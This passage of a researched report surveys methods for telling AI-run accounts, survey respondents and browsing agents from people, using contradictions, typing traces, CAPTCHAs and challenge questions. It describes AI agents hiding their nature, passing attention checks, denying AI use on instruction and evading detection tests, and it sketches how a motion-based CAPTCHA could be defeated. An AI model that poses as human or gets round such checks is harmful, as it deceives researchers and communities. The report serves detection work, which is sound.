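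A reduction of that size would make contradictions much less useful to a moderator. Suppose 40% of artificial accounts and 4% of human ones contradict themselves about a basic fact, such as whether they have children. A contradiction then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of the account being artificial. If training cut the 40% by 55%, to 18%, the ratio would fall to 4.5. The absence of contradictions would also be weaker evidence that an account is human, with a ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.63.

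Drift can make a character easier to recognize. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated speakers at civic meetings and tested how accurately turns could be matched to the right speaker early and late in the simulation. Training the models on their speakers reduced the average change in accuracy between early and late turns from 0.128 to 0.080. In the trained models, later turns were often easier to match than early ones, apparently because the transcript came to look more like the training data as it grew.

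None of this training would have helped the Zurich accounts, whose problem was a lack of memory between threads. That problem is easier to fix. Olejnik, whose experiment with political personas appeared at the start of the report, lists a memory for biographical details among the five components that an automated influence campaign needs. The others are a capable model, persona prompts, rules for when to act, and connections to the platforms. The memory could be a short file for each account ("two daughters, retired in 2019, bad knee") that the program adds to every prompt. The program must also update the file with each new detail the model invents. If the model gives marlow72 a brother in one reply and the program fails to record it, a later reply may describe marlow72 as an only child.

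### Accounts that are too steady

The opposite sign is the excessive consistency that Olejnik saw in the political personas. The four models were Qwen3-30B, Gemma-3-27B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemini Nano, all small enough to run on a good home computer or, in the case of Gemini Nano, inside a web browser. The debate threads came from r/changemyview, and the models replied in character once to the original post and once to the comment that had won the poster over, which made 11,520 replies in all. Qwen scored them for how well they fitted the character's style, tone and political stance, and gave each a second score for ideology:

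ideology score = 0.6 × adherence + 0.3 × intensity + 0.1 × marker

Adherence and intensity run from 1 to 5, and the marker is 1 if the reply contains a typical theme of that ideology and 0 otherwise. The highest possible score is therefore 4.6.

Every model's replies fit the character well, with medians between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. Arguing against a winning comment made the replies more ideological, raising the average score from 3.4–3.7, depending on the model, to 3.9–4.1. Among the far-left and far-right characters, the share of extreme replies rose from 42–64% to 69–85%.

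Some of the consistency across topics comes from the scale, which has a maximum of 4.6. When the aggressive, sarcastic far-right character argued back, it averaged 4.5 or 4.6 with every model, so its scores had almost no room to vary. But the calm, analytical far-right character's scores varied about four times as much as the typical character's, with a standard deviation of 23% of the mean.

The experiment also tested consistency across topics, not over time. Each reply started fresh from the full persona prompt and one or two comments, the conditions under which drift is least likely to appear. No character had to defend a view for twenty messages or had a chance to concede a point later. This may be why Olejnik found that opposition strengthened a character's views, while in the 2024 debate experiment it made personas less stable.

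Olejnik's experiment lacks a human baseline, but the r/changemyview archive that supplied its threads could provide one, since it holds many comments by the same debaters. Applying the same scoring to people who have each commented in dozens of threads would show how much a committed partisan varies.

Tests of political steadiness would probably have missed the Zurich accounts, because they took whatever side the poster didn't. But the length of their comments may have been too steady. Half of the comments that Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed were between 200 and 256 words long, a narrow range for 33 supposedly different people on a forum where comments can run from one line to an essay. They also report that 93.3% of the comments contained disagreement or correction and 74.8% cited an outside source, and that earlier studies found both to be less common in human replies on the forum. Jaidka and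 Ahmed did not compare the accounts with people in the same threads, so their figures can't be turned into likelihood ratios.

### Goals and what they reveal

marlow72 keeps mentioning one brand of heat pump. An account that repeatedly steers conversations toward a purchase, a vote or a link probably has a purpose that it isn't admitting to. But a human marketer paid to praise heat pumps has the same purpose. So does a romance scammer who types every message by hand from a script before asking the victim for money. A goal is good evidence of manipulation, and it is evidence of a program only to the extent that programs do the manipulating.

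Suppose 100 of the quiet forum's 10,000 accounts are artificial, and 60 of those secretly promote a product, as do 99 of the 9,900 human accounts. Promotion then has a likelihood ratio of 60, but a promoter picked at random has only a 38% chance of being artificial. Now suppose a marketing firm replaces 50 of its human promoters with programs. The forum still has 159 promoters pushing the same products, but the chance that a randomly picked one is artificial rises to 69%. How strongly an account's goal indicates that it is artificial therefore depends on how cheap programs are compared with staff, which a moderator can't learn from the conversation itself.

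Combining goals with contradictions is risky for a similar reason. Both are signs of an invented identity, and people invent identities too. A moderator who finds that a promoter has also contradicted itself would multiply the odds by the ratio of 10 from above, raising the chance that the account is artificial from 38% to 86%. But a human marketer who plays fifteen invented customers will also make mistakes, such as forgetting which of them have daughters. If human promoters contradict themselves as often as artificial ones do, the contradiction adds no evidence and the chance stays at 38%.

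The operator's aim can still help a moderator decide what to do. A forum that bans hidden advertising can remove marlow72 for promoting heat pumps without determining whether a person or an AI writes the posts. If the rule is against undisclosed AI, as it was on r/changemyview, the moderator needs evidence that an AI writes the posts.

### Accounts that work together

A goal is easier to recognize when many accounts share it. Schroeder and colleagues have warned of "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI agents that coordinate and adjust their behavior to get more engagement. Olejnik describes their paper as a conceptual model of the risk, without measurements, so it isn't evidence of how common such swarms are or how well anyone can detect them. Older botnets were often detectable because their accounts did the same thing at the same time, as when the accounts in Rome all retweeted one politician.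 But a language model can give each account in a group its own wording, opinions and hobbies.

The Zurich accounts' comments were spread over almost as many threads as there were comments, so the accounts hardly ever appeared together and could not have backed one another up or created a false majority. But they all ran on a single program with fixed rules. It never replied within ten minutes of a post, and it aimed for a delay of about 15 minutes. It also skipped any topic that required knowledge of events after 2023. MacGregor recalls that the forum was full of posts about the US election during those months, so an account that commented every day but never on the news would have had a strange gap in its history.

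One such account proves little, because many people are tired of politics. Thirteen accounts with the same gap, the same delay and comments of the same length would be much harder to explain by chance. An investigator could have looked for this pattern by comparing all the forum's frequent commenters, though the researchers' review of each comment may have made the delays less regular. Finding the group would have shown that the accounts had a common operator but, as with the social bots on Twitter, not that a program wrote the comments.

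### People who lie, forget and change their minds

Humans have never been completely consistent about themselves online. On Community Signal, the host Patrick O'Keefe recalled that Reddit's founders had created phony accounts and that the cartoonist Scott Adams had once posed as one of his own fans. People also alter details to protect their privacy, share an account with a spouse, or exaggerate to win an argument. Contradictions should therefore count against an account only if they are of a kind that honest people rarely produce.

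Changes of opinion fail that test, especially on a forum that exists to encourage them. By the draft's count, about one human reply in 37 earned a delta, a person's public admission that their view had changed. Values may be more useful. In the work by Kovač and colleagues mentioned at the start of the report, people's values were more stable than those of most models, so large swings in what an account cares about may be mild evidence that it is run by a program. But that work measured values with a 40-item questionnaire, which few forum members would agree to fill in, and values are hard to infer from posts about practical subjects such as boilers.

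Basic facts are more promising because people seldom forget whether they have children, even if they misremember when they bought a car. A flat contradiction about such a fact suggests that at least one statement was untrue, but it doesn't show whether a person or a program made it up.

An account that says more about itself also has more chances to contradict itself. The account marlow72 has posted about 4,800 times in four months. If one post in fifty mentions something personal, that makes 96 claims and 4,560 pairs of claims that could contradict each other. A member who has made ten personal remarks has 45 pairs. With about a hundred times as many pairs, a talkative person could easily have one contradiction on record when a quieter one has none, so a fair comparison would use human accounts that have said as much about themselves.

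The moderator could also question the account. Olejnik suggests asking a suspected account the same question several times in different words to see whether the answers stay consistent. An honest owner might explain that the daughters are stepdaughters, or that a brother also uses the account, but a human liar or a program that can read its old posts might offer the same explanation. If marlow72 describes the daughters in detail on Monday and denies having any on Tuesday, the owner is much less likely to be a real electrician who is forgetful or private. The electrician is then probably invented, though either a program or a careless human could be writing his posts.

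## Online surveys and browsing agents

A researcher who runs an online survey usually sees each respondent once, so they can't search for contradictions across four months of posts, as the moderator can with marlow72. The researcher also knows little about respondents except that they are taking part for a dollar or two. Written answers are often only a dozen words long, which is too short for most AI-text detectors. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, says its detector for survey answers has more than 99% precision, meaning that over 99% of the answers it flags come from AI. But precision depends on how common AI answers are in the sample, and it doesn't measure how many of them the detector misses.

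Researchers have long relied on attention checks, such as an item that tells the respondent to select "disagree". *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that these checks were meant to catch careless people, and that most survey platforms do little to verify that respondents are human.

### A program that passes attention checks

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents a program that completes whole surveys. One part reads the page and enters the answers, and OpenAI's o4-mini model chooses them. For each survey, the program gets a random persona with an age, education, income and home state, weighted to match the US population. It also keeps a record of its earlier answers.

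Westwood gave the program 20 attention checks, 300 times each, and it made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. In another question, Westwood instructed respondents to type 17 if they were human and the first five digits of pi if they were language models. The program typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model but beyond most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

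The program's record of its earlier answers kept its life stories coherent. For example, personas over 65 reported about three children on average and no time spent at children's sports. The other two kinds of inconsistency were easier to find. The personas named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for ordinary respondents. On a questionnaire that measures a taste for chaos, the program never endorsed two of the items, whatever its persona.

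Westwood did not give the attention checks to people for comparison. If 90% of human respondents pass a check, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which is almost no evidence that the respondent is a program, while a failure has a ratio of about 0.02, which is strong evidence of a human. A researcher who removes everyone who fails would therefore slightly raise the share of such programs among the remaining respondents.

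### What the browser recorded

A survey page can also record how a respondent enters an answer. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recruited 250 people in July and August 2025 for a survey about drones and privacy, 150 through Prolific and 100 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. With the participants' consent, a script logged pasting, keystrokes, browser tab switches, mouse activity and timing.

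The study had no ground truth about which participants used AI, so Xu and Malkin read the answers and logs and wrote rules that matched their suspicions. They counted people as suspected AI users if they had copied a passage of the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, or had pasted at least once per open-ended question. They also counted anyone who admitted using AI or whose pasted text included words from a chatbot's interface, such as "Ask ChatGPT". A single copy or paste was not enough, since 30.7% of participants had done that.

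These rules flagged 8% of Prolific participants who took the standard five-minute survey and 2% of those who took a ten-minute version. They flagged nobody in a third Prolific group, whom the researchers had asked not to use AI, though a drop from 8% to 0% could be chance in groups of 50. On Mechanical Turk, the rules flagged 83.7% of participants who took the standard survey.

The table compares the 46 suspected AI users with the other 153 participants who could paste. The tab-switching shares are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

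| | Suspected AI users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Switched tabs at least once per open-ended question | 52% | 12% |
| Average number of mouse clicks | 71.8 | 69.1 |
| Median time to finish | 10.1 minutes | 6.2 minutes |
| Answered the comprehension question correctly | 67% | 91% |
| Chose a scientist as a dinner guest | 35% | 1% |

Frequent tab switching agreed with the rules for 79.9% of participants, but a test that flagged nobody would have agreed for 76.9%. Its likelihood ratio is about 4.4, and some of that comes from the rules themselves, since people usually have to leave the page to find something to paste. Mouse clicks did not help identify suspected AI users, and Xu and Malkin did not analyze pointer movement. Suspected AI users took longer to finish, if anything, so discarding the fastest responses would not have removed them. Nothing about their keystroke rhythm was suspicious.

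Any difference in the table could also be partly a difference between Mechanical Turk and Prolific workers. The published rates imply that 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the other 153 participants came from Prolific. Comparing suspected and unsuspected workers within Mechanical Turk would avoid this problem, but only eight of its workers in the standard survey were unsuspected.

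### Human raters and trick questions

Two researchers also rated how likely each participant's answers were to come from AI. They suspected 17.9% of participants, and the rules had flagged 80% of those suspects. The raters cleared 11 participants whom the rules had flagged and suspected 6 whom the rules had not. The study had no ground truth to show whether the raters or the rules were right in those 17 cases. Some agreement was likely anyway, because Xu and Malkin had read the answers when they wrote the rules.

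Raters had more evidence than participants in a ten-minute group chat because they could compare many answers to the same question. Suspected AI answers to one question about drone data had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for the rest. Xu and Malkin think raters did well mainly because few respondents were trying to hide their use of AI.

Some attention checks distinguished suspected AI users from other participants in a way their designers had not intended. Asked whom they would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist (six named Alan Turing), compared with one of the other 153 participants. The likelihood ratio for naming a scientist is about 53, but it depends on that one participant and on how chatbots tended to answer in 2025.

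The comprehension question gave the opposite result to Westwood's attention checks. Suspected AI users got it wrong more often, even though the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried all got it right. The suspected users probably pasted AI answers into the text boxes and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them. A wrong answer can therefore be evidence that a person used a chatbot and evidence against a program completing the survey alone.

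### Blocking paste

Xu and Malkin prevented another 51 Mechanical Turk workers from copying or pasting. Of these, 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. No keystroke data came with 13.7% of the responses, perhaps because those workers had disabled the script that recorded it. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% of the group still used AI.

That estimate can't be compared directly with the earlier 83.7%, because blocking paste also removed the main evidence of AI use. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing paste and recording it. They suspect a block would do less harm on platforms with more conscientious workers.

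### People with chatbots and agents on their own

Someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer has opened the survey themselves, and may have used the chatbot only to translate an answer or tidy the wording. A browsing agent, a program that uses a language model to operate a web browser, can complete the survey with nobody watching. Rilla, Werner and colleagues call the first case partial mediation and the second full delegation, and describe them as the ends of a continuum (*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, 2025). Recording pastes is a good way to catch partial mediation but can miss full delegation.

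Xu and Malkin believe that none of their participants used a browsing agent, so they tested three agents themselves in February 2026. They ran each one 30 times on each of three versions of the survey. The table shows how many runs ended in a completed survey.

| Agent | Standard survey | Survey asking for no AI | Paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 17 | 0 | 18 |
| Perplexity | 21 | 7 | 0 |
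| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini always declined to complete the survey because it needed authentic human responses. Claude declined every time the survey asked participants not to use AI. When the agents did finish, they reported using AI in 61 of 63 surveys. Asking about AI use takes almost no effort, and a "yes" is strong evidence. A "no" is much weaker evidence, because a user can tell an agent to deny it, and Westwood's program concealed what it was every time.

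Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, so logging paste events detected it and blocking pasting stopped it. Claude's agent produced neither paste events nor keystrokes, so a researcher who checked only for pasting would have missed it. A long answer that appears without keystrokes is suspicious in itself, but researchers can notice this only if the survey also records typing.

Tests for automated respondents can also disagree with each other. In a study on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues hid an instruction in white text that software could read but people could not see. Sixteen participants included the keyword it asked for, but only two of them got a low score from reCAPTCHA v3, a Google service that rates how human a visitor's behavior looks. The hidden text may catch people who copy a whole page into a chatbot but operate the browser themselves.

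### Testing the tests on known humans

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) knew which respondents were people and which were agents. Xu and Malkin did not have this information. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues watched 211 people take a survey in person and ran commercial browsing agents on the same survey. It contained 12 tests for AI, some with pictures or sound, and they kept the five that most clearly separated people from agents. Every agent with simple instructions failed at least one of the five, compared with 2.4% of the people, so failing at least one has a likelihood ratio of about 42.

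The best single test was based on typing and flagged text entered unusually fast, at too even a pace, with too few keystrokes or with unusual patterns of pasting. It flagged all of those agents and none of the 211 people, though with a sample that small the true false positive rate could be as high as 1.7%.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the survey on seven online platforms, where the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those respondents were people, and a standard correction removes the expected false alarms:

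share of agents = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If the true positive rate is 100%, the estimated share of agents is about 4% on Prolific and 40% on Mechanical Turk. A flagged respondent would have a 62% chance of being an agent on Prolific and a 96% chance on Mechanical Turk. These estimates assume that people at home behave like people under supervision. Someone at home can look up an answer or paste one in, so the real false positive rate is probably higher and the share of agents lower. The 6% flag rate on Prolific was not significantly different from the rate among the supervised people.

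Six outside experts built agents to evade detection without seeing the survey, and the tests caught all six agents. A seventh agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practice on them, escaped every test it tried to evade. It took 22.5 minutes, versus 8.2 for a person, and each run cost $6.23 to earn a $1 payment. That loss would deter someone who takes surveys for money, but not someone who wants to change a poll. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. Running the agent 52 times would cost about $324, once someone had built it and got it into the sample.

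### How many respondents are agents

The hardest part for an artificial respondent may be getting into the sample. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood's program passed isolated surveys but never had to avoid detection on a platform that tracks its members over time. Prolific, for example, checks identities and devices and compares a member's behavior across many surveys. Each researcher may see a respondent only once, but the company can see a long account history that researchers cannot. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

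Prolific also funded *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The paper's estimates are much lower than the others, partly because the studies counted different things.

| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Signs of any AI help with written answers | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |
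| Zhang and colleagues | Failing at least one of five tests | 41% | 6% to 20% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Signs of an agent in the browser environment | 11% to 16% | 1% or less |

According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's checker correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify this, because Prolific has not let them test the checker. The low flagging rates show that it seldom flags people, because if it flags at most 1% of everyone on a platform, it can't be flagging many more than 1% of the humans there. The rates don't measure how many agents of other kinds it misses.

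The researchers think most of the flagged responses came from the simple scripted bots that have troubled surveys for decades, rather than from language models. The responses showed poor comprehension and little consistency, while the chatbots the researchers tested did better than people on nearly every measure.

### Typing, scrolling and pauses on ordinary websites

Any website can record the same traces as a survey page. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a site where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied in a forum. They recorded about 1,000 visits by each of seven browsing agents and 546 visits by 56 undergraduates.

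Some agents pasted text or filled in a field all at once, and three pressed keys only 1 to 10 milliseconds apart on average. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly. The students' pointers moved continuously across the page, while an agent's pointer appeared at the spot it was about to click. *Whose Agent Are You?* recorded more than 150 pixels of pointer movement by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT in one task, but those pointers could still have jumped, because a 150-pixel jump also counts as 150 pixels of movement.

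Agents scrolled in jumps. Most scrolled less than the students, but ChatGPT's agent scrolled farther and for longer, so the amount of scrolling is a poor test by itself.

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on 50 such measures to identify the agent or recognize a human. Its F1 score, which combines how many cases it finds with how often its labels are right, was 0.999 out of 1. On a task left out of its training, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Some errors confused one agent with another, so the drop doesn't measure how many students the classifier would mistake for agents. Adding technical details of the browser, such as screen size and fonts, raised the score on new tasks to at least 0.93.

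Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, distinguished six agents from humans using only technical details of the connection and browser. Attempts to hide the automation often made an agent easier to detect. But the researchers collected their human baseline from their own machines, which had a much narrower range of browsers than the public uses.

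Pauses are an obvious cue, because an agent has to wait for its language model to choose the next step. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) reports a median gap between website requests of 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 for people and 0.4 for simple bots. Its classifiers recognized all 24 human visits in the test as human. But those visits came from only four people, and even 24 independent visits without an error would be compatible with a false positive rate of 14%.

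Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, also expected pauses to help, but found that they could drop every measure of pauses and still catch every agent. The agents were identifiable because the software controlling the browser did not produce the stream of small signals that a physical mouse and scroll wheel send. This cue would presumably disappear if the same language model used different software to control the browser.

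Choudhary and colleagues tested four classifiers trained to distinguish only humans from ordinary bots. Three labeled 30% to 39% of the agents' sessions as human, and the fourth labeled them all as bots. Adding "agent" as a third category eliminated the errors. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep bots out, while the agents did other tasks. The result held when the researchers removed measures of typing and scrolling, which the puzzles didn't require, but the two sets of recordings could still differ in ways unrelated to who was using the mouse. *FP-Agent* avoids this problem because its students and agents did the same tasks on the same site.

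### Bots posing as agents and agents posing as people

A browser sends each website a name identifying its software, but any program can send a false one. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports figures from the security company Cequence on an online marketplace that received 414,210 visits from a supposed AI agent in one October week. Every visit went to the sign-in page and failed. The visits came from attackers trying stolen passwords under the agent's name.

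At a telephone company, by contrast, a real AI agent was signing in for customers, reading their bills and putting devices in their carts while appearing to be an ordinary desktop browser. When a new version of that browser came out, customers took about two weeks to switch, but almost all of the agent's traffic switched within 48 hours. A single visit would not have revealed this, because the evidence came from many visitors doing the same thing at once, as with the Twitter accounts that all retweeted a candidate for mayor of Rome.

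The telephone company let the agent continue under monitoring because the company's customers had apparently sent it. The same agent's answers would be useless to a survey researcher, even if it openly identified itself, because the survey is supposed to collect a person's opinions.

### A detection rate on its own

In October 2026, Resemble AI released a detector for browsing agents. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, reports that in the company's own test, the detector caught at least 98.8% of agents built to hide their automation, while six rival tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8%. Resemble AI did not publish the number of sessions, a list of the agents or a false positive rate.

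The tool caught 98.8% of agents, but without its false positive rate, we can't tell how reliable its flags are. On a site where 1% of visitors are agents, a flag would be correct 91% of the time if the tool wrongly flagged 0.1% of people, but only 9% of the time if it wrongly flagged 10%. Another tool that caught only 14.8% of agents but wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 would be correct 94% of the time, so its flags could be better evidence even though it misses most agents. In an extreme case, one of Choudhary and colleagues' classifiers, which used a single measure, caught 100% of agents by labeling every visitor an agent.

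The number of sessions matters because 98.8% could come from one miss in 84 sessions or about 1,000 in 84,000, and the second result would be far more certain. The choice of agents matters too. If the company trained its tool on the same agents, or picked ones it knew its rivals missed, the comparison would be weak evidence of how well the tools detect agents on other websites.

### People whose input looks mechanical

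Suppose Marlow really is a retired electrician with arthritis, and the forum starts recording how its members type. He might use dictation software, which can put a whole sentence into a text box at once, without keystrokes, much as Claude's agent did in the survey. A blind member may navigate with a screen reader and keyboard, so the pointer never moves. Password managers and autocomplete also fill in fields instantly, and Zhang and colleagues designed their typing test to allow for autocomplete.

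The studies of websites provide little evidence about such people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their undergraduates don't represent the full range of human behavior. Choudhary and colleagues used recordings of people solving visual puzzles with a mouse, so their data leaves out anyone who can't see the puzzle or use a mouse.

A low overall false positive rate can hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose 3% of the people on the quiet forum use assistive technology, and a typing test wrongly flags half of them but nobody else. Its overall false positive rate would be only 1.5%. Among 10,000 accounts, it would flag about 149 people and at most 100 artificial agents. A moderator who suspended every flagged account would remove half the members who use assistive technology. Testing the detector on these members, and reporting their false positive rate separately, would reveal the problem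 before anyone was suspended.

Some people may also rely on a browsing agent because they find websites hard to use. A site with no reason to exclude them can limit its checks to actions that could do harm. Cequence recommends extra verification for payments and account changes. In its sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products.

Agents can also identify themselves by adding a cryptographic signature to their requests, as in Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard that Wang and colleagues describe. A signature is much harder to fake than a name, so a marketplace that required one could have rejected the password thieves' false claim immediately. But signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list four of their seven agents as not taking part. A valid signature shows which agent is visiting, but an unsigned request could come from either a person or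 an agent that doesn't sign.

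## Questions that are easy for people and hard for machines

A moderator who studies marlow72's post times or word statistics has to wait for the account to post something revealing. The moderator can test the account more directly with a challenge, which is a task that people can do and programs can't, or the reverse. The answer is treated as evidence of whether a person or a program is replying. Websites have used challenges for more than twenty years, but each one works only until programs can pass it. Several questions that exposed language models in 2023 no longer do, and on a set of elementary questions from November 2026, the best models made fewer mistakes than human raters.

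### CAPTCHAs

The best-known challenge is the CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Luis von Ahn and colleagues set out the idea in a 2003 paper. A website chooses a problem that people find easy but AI researchers haven't solved, and visitors must solve it before they can, say, open an account. Early CAPTCHAs asked visitors to type distorted letters. Later ones asked them to pick out the pictures with traffic lights, drag a puzzle piece into place or type a word from a recording.

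Distorted letters no longer stop good AI agents. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. Four of the five leading models read every distorted text correctly. The table shows how the three best agents did on some of the other kinds.

| CAPTCHA | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type distorted text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick the images in a category | 98% | 73% | 98% |
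| Move a slider to the right spot | 98% | 92% | 69% |
| Put scrambled tiles back in order | 97% | 54% | 37% |
| Click icons in a given order | 56% | 28% | 25% |
| Average of all ten kinds | 90% | 74% | 70% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than Opus from the same company, averaged only 35%, so how well a CAPTCHA works depends heavily on which model the agent's operator chose. All these models are older than the leading ones of December 2026.

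Agents' scores on puzzles fell when Song and colleagues surrounded the puzzles with distracting page content, and fell further when a correct answer counted only if the agent's clicks and drags supported it. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) compared agents with people on CAPTCHAs made of picture tiles and found no significant difference in accuracy. However, the order of clicks and how often the solver switched rows or columns reliably distinguished agents from people, so a website can learn more from how a visitor solves such a puzzle than from the answer.

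Designers can also look for new puzzles that agents can't solve. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), which used 20 kinds of puzzle, the best agents' success rate was 53.3 percentage points below people's. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) reports that people solved 98.8% of its puzzles, in 31 seconds on average, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 5.9%. GPT-5.2 was therefore about 78 times as likely as a person to fail a puzzle (the likelihood ratio). Models that reasoned at length could take 16 to 77 minutes on one complex puzzle, so a time limit would have stopped them even when they found the answer. GPT-5.2 is about a year old, and the gap may already be smaller for newer models.

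### A number visible only in motion

*Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (Bleeker and Gotsch, 2025) describes a test that hides a number in a video so that no single frame shows it. The test fills both the number and its background with random black and white pixels, so a program that examines the frames one at a time finds only noise. When the video plays, the number and the background move and change size differently, which lets people see the number.

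Of 182 managers in an online survey, 181 (99.5%) typed the right number, and they took an average of 10.7 seconds, including the time to read the instructions. In a supervised test, all 27 students who saw the video got it right. They did not take significantly longer to complete the survey than 12 students who did not see the video.

Bleeker and Gotsch gave GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten tries each at reading the number 243 in a video. Gemini confidently named wrong numbers. GPT-5-Thinking wrote code that averaged the frames and measured how much each pixel varied, then gave up after several minutes. Explaining the trick to the models did not help. People made one error in 182 tries, so if every AI agent failed, a failure would have a likelihood ratio of about 180 in favor of the agent being artificial. That error count is also consistent with a true human failure rate of 3%, which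 would lower the ratio to about 33.

A program could find the number by comparing frames. If the number stays still while the background slides past, every pixel in the number keeps its color from one frame to the next, while a background pixel changes color half the time. Over ten frames, only about one background pixel in 500 would never change, so a map of the unchanged pixels would show the number. If the number also moves and changes size, as the models were told it did, the program first has to find and undo those changes by trying different shifts and scales. That takes more computing, but once someone has written the program, any agent can use it. An operator could also watch the 100 ready-made videos that Bleeker and Gotsch published and store the answers.

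They expect models to pass the test eventually and suggest using more complicated movements when that happens. The two models they tested failed, but both are well behind the leading models of December 2026, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent built today would do.

The test also excludes people who can't see the video. Bleeker and Gotsch say they haven't adequately studied the seizure risk for people with photosensitive epilepsy, and they recommend a warning before the test. Their 99.5% comes from managers who take online surveys, and it could be lower on a home-repair forum with many retired members. The forum could offer a spoken alternative, but an agent could choose that version too, so the test would be only as hard for agents as the easier version.

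### Single questions in 2023

A moderator can also put a challenge in an ordinary message. In *Bot or Human?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) looked for questions that could distinguish people from language models by a single answer. Some asked how many times a letter appears in a string of 30 characters. Others gave a rule for substituting letters and asked how a word would be spelled under it. In one example, p becomes m, e becomes a, a becomes n, c becomes g and h becomes o, so "peach" becomes "mango", but GPT-3.5 answered "mnong".

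The remaining text puzzles involved making three different random edits to a string of zeros and ones, or counting the islands on a small map, where an island is a group of touching squares. Wang and colleagues also turned pictures into text art, which is drawn with keyboard characters, and asked which drawings contained a cat, how far to rotate them, or which fragment came from which drawing.

Ten people answered ten questions of each kind. They had 10 seconds per question, or 30 for random edits and text art.

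| Question | People correct | GPT-4 correct | GPT-4 writing code, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Substitute letters | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| Make random edits | 100% | 6% | 100% |
| Count islands | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| Text art: find the object | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| Text art: rotate it | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Text art: match a fragment | 94% | 25% | 0% |
| Recall long lists or rare facts | 6% | 99% | – |
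| Multiply four-digit numbers | 2% | 99% | – |

Counting letters is hard for a language model because it receives text as tokens rather than letters. GPT-4 scored 25% on matching fragments, which is no better than guessing among four options.

In 2023, a wrong letter count was strong evidence that an agent was artificial. If people miscount 3% of the time, GPT-4, with its 79% error rate, was about 26 times as likely as a person to answer wrongly. But the human error rate is uncertain, because all 100 human answers came from ten people, none over 50. A 72-year-old with arthritis might not be able to count fifteen scattered letters and type the answer within 10 seconds.

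GPT-4 scored 100% on each of the four text puzzles when Wang and colleagues told it to solve them by writing a short Python program. The answers of an agent that did this wouldn't distinguish it from a person. In 2023, somebody had to tell the model to write code, but Wang and colleagues warned that future models might recognize such tasks on their own. Text art stayed difficult for longer. Writing code didn't help GPT-4 with it, and the later model GPT-4o, which can process images, managed only the simplest examples.

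### Questions that people fail

Wang and colleagues also tested questions that are hard for people and easy for machines, such as the capitals of all fifty US states, the weight of the world's heaviest lemon in grams, and the product of two four-digit numbers. Every model they tested got at least 93% of these right, while people mostly failed. A correct product from GPT-4 would have had a likelihood ratio of about 50 in favor of a machine.

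The multiplication score probably understates what people can do. Answers within 10% of the true product counted as correct, and rounding is often enough for that. For example, rounding 4,812 × 6,230 to 5,000 × 6,000 gives 30 million, which is within 0.1% of the exact answer. But people often replied "I don't know", perhaps because they thought they had to be exact. A person who estimated well might have looked like a machine. The time limit also matters, because on a forum without one, anyone can use a calculator or look up a lemon.

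A more basic problem is that a prompt can make an agent hide what it knows, as in the Turing tests, though no prompt will help it see a hidden number. Westwood's survey program declined tasks that most people can't do 97.7% of the time. If an agent declined four-digit multiplications as often, it would answer correctly about 2.3% of the time, compared with 2% for people, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 50 to about 1.2.

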